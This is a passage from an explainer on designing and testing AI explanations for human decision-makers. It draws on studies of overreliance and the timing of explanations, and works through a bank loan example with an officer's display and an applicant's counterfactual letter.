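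Another way to make people think is to give them only part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People could check the suggested answer in both tasks, so the result may differ for loan decisions.

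### Explaining before or after people decide

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of explanations with eight professionals who analyse sleep recordings. They marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, alone, with an AI's marks, or with its marks and an explanation. The explanation showed which signals had most influenced the AI, along with the AI's confidence. The professionals received help either from the start or only as a check after making their own marks.

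When the AI served as a later check, explanations improved the median score for locating arousals by about 30% compared with showing only the AI's marks. Using the AI as a later check also improved the total count of arousals, which matters more for diagnosis. Both the explanations and the later check took extra time, and most of the professionals preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would use the system with few or no changes.

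The accuracy measure may favour the AI. Kraft and colleagues measured these gains against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so professionals who moved closer to its marks would tend to score better even where other experts would disagree with that standard. The experiment also can't show whether the confidence display or the highlighted signals helped more.

Still, the result fits the apartment experiments, in which researchers found no harm from showing people the model's workings when they made their own estimates first. A bank could ask officers to decide before they see the model's output, at least for large loans and for applicants close to the 20% limit, where the extra time is most likely to be worthwhile.

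### Adapting explanations to the reader

Shortening every explanation is not a reliable way to help people. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health with ChatGPT and Gemini. It treated repeated requests and requests for clarification as signs of difficulty, and found no fixed relationship between these signs and response length. More varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests when responses were short, but this association weakened as responses got longer.

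These are correlations, and someone may rephrase a question out of curiosity rather than confusion. But the paper also cites an experiment in which Friedman and colleagues varied the length of a language model's explanations. When the model's reasoning was wrong, people noticed errors most accurately with medium-length explanations.

A language model can also rewrite an explanation for each reader. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose design principles for this, based on earlier theories and interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They want explanations to fit a professional's knowledge and situation, and sometimes to prioritize what makes sense in context over full detail about the algorithm. They did not test the principles in an experiment.

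A language model could adapt the reasons to whatever each reader finds convincing. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the model a fixed list of checked facts about Dana's application and letting it change only their wording, order and level of detail. Someone should still compare the text with the list, because leaving out one fact can make the others misleading.

### Narrowing the choice before a full experiment

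Testing every format on loan officers would be expensive, so the bank should rule most of them out first. It has to start by naming the decision and the cost of each kind of error. A goal such as "help officers reject more of the model's bad approvals without refusing more good customers" can be tested by counting both kinds of error, while "help officers understand the model" is too vague.

The bank should then measure how well officers judge past applications, both without help and with only the model's output. In the meal experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient for 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, so many of those who accepted its mistakes probably knew enough to do better. They needed a reason to use what they knew more than they needed to learn about carbohydrates. If loan officers working alone also miss the bad loans, making them stop and think will probably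 not be enough.

From these results, the bank can estimate how much an explanation could still add, as in the earlier example, where officers had 7 points left to gain. The possible gain also determines how many people an experiment needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of equal size,

people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of scores ÷ expected gain)²

If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, as in the experiment on income and reoffending, the bank needs about 26 officers per group to detect a gain of 7 points and 144 to detect a gain of 3. A bank with 60 officers could therefore detect only a large gain. A within-participants design would need fewer officers. Each officer would review different applications in each condition, with the conditions in random order.

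Simulated readers, which are programs that use an explanation to answer the questions a person would face, can help choose which formats to test. The bank could have a simulated reader apply the if-then rule to 1,000 past refusals, raise each applicant's income to just over £40,000, and run the altered applications through the actual model. The model would still refuse Dana, so the bank would learn that the rule gives bad advice before any applicant relied on that advice.

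A simulated reader is more useful for ruling out explanation formats than for choosing the best one. If a program that reads everything and calculates perfectly can't answer a question from an explanation, people probably can't either. But people may still fail when the program succeeds, as they mostly did with the GPT-4 explanations that helped language models so much.

More realistic programs don't remove the need for human participants. CoXAM, for example, was fitted to the answers of the same people it imitated. A simulated officer skips text, gets tired or trusts a confident sentence only if its designer has built in that behaviour, but the bank often needs to find out how frequently real officers do these things.

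The final experiment should have real officers review past applications with known outcomes under their usual time limits, and one group should see the model's output without an explanation. Researchers should report results separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, because test sets often contain a higher share of model errors than real work does.

### One refusal, two readers

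Dana and the officer who reviews the application need different explanations because they have different tasks. The officer has to catch the model's mistakes, while Dana wants to know how to get a loan.

| | Loan officer | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model wrong about this applicant? | What would change the decision? |
| Main explanation | Weights linked to the documents behind them | Two or three counterfactuals |
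| Safeguard | The officer records her own decision first | The bank runs each change through the actual model |
| Test | Past applications with known outcomes and planted data errors | Questions about which changes would reverse the refusal |

Suppose Dana also earns £15,000 a year from a second job that the bank failed to record. The officer sees that low income added 12 points to Dana's risk, more than any other factor, and clicks on that weight to open Dana's payslips. They show a total income of £45,000, which lowers the estimated risk to 20%, within the bank's limit. The officer used the weight to see where an error would matter most, and the payslips to confirm that there was one. The display could also warn the officer about unusual applications, as the outlier message did in the apartment experiments.

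A counterfactual alone would have been less useful to her. "Had the income been £45,000, the bank would have granted the loan" describes the model correctly, but it doesn't give her the evidence that Dana already earns that much. Chae and colleagues' experiment is only weak evidence that counterfactuals improve loan decisions.

Now suppose the recorded income was correct. Dana's letter could tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, or with £36,000 and no missed payments. The second option may be more realistic, because the model counts only payments missed in the past year. The letter should add that income counted most against her, followed by missed payments, so she doesn't have to guess this from the counterfactuals. It should also list the facts the bank used, since she may be the only person who can spot an error in them.

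Fidelity matters especially in Dana's letter because she may spend a year following its advice. If the suggested change works only in a surrogate model, she could waste that year. Even accurate advice holds only for the current model, so the letter should state that the bank may change its rules before she applies again.

The two explanations also need separate tests. Officers' accuracy on past loans doesn't measure whether applicants understand the letter, and applicants who find the letter clear may still misread it. The bank could show members of the public several invented refusals, ask which changes would lead to approval, and compare their answers with the model's outputs.

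### From small lay samples to professional users

Most of this evidence comes from members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. According to Kraft and colleagues, only about 5% of evaluations of explanation methods involve real users doing their real work. They also cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from AI explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. An improvement among lay people may therefore shrink or disappear among professionals such as loan officers. The sleep experiment did test professionals, but eight people are too few to show how their whole profession would respond.

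Experiments with laypeople can still help a designer decide what to test. The apartment results might not transfer to estate agents, but even people with expertise can skip an explanation when the AI agrees with their first choice, and a busy officer may do so too. The bank's own test should therefore include wrong outputs that match what most officers would decide at first glance.

The bank also needs more evidence for changes that are hard to undo or take up officers' time. Linking each weight to a document is easy to undo and useful for other reasons, so it needs less evidence. A 30-second wait on each application would take 25 minutes a day from an officer who handles 50, so the bank should first confirm in its own trial that the wait helps.

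The bank can continue the experiment after launch by randomly choosing which branches get the new explanation first. After telling officers it will do this, it can mix a few past applications with known model errors into their normal work and compare how many errors each group catches. It should repeat the comparison several months later, when officers have learned the display and may have stopped reading it.
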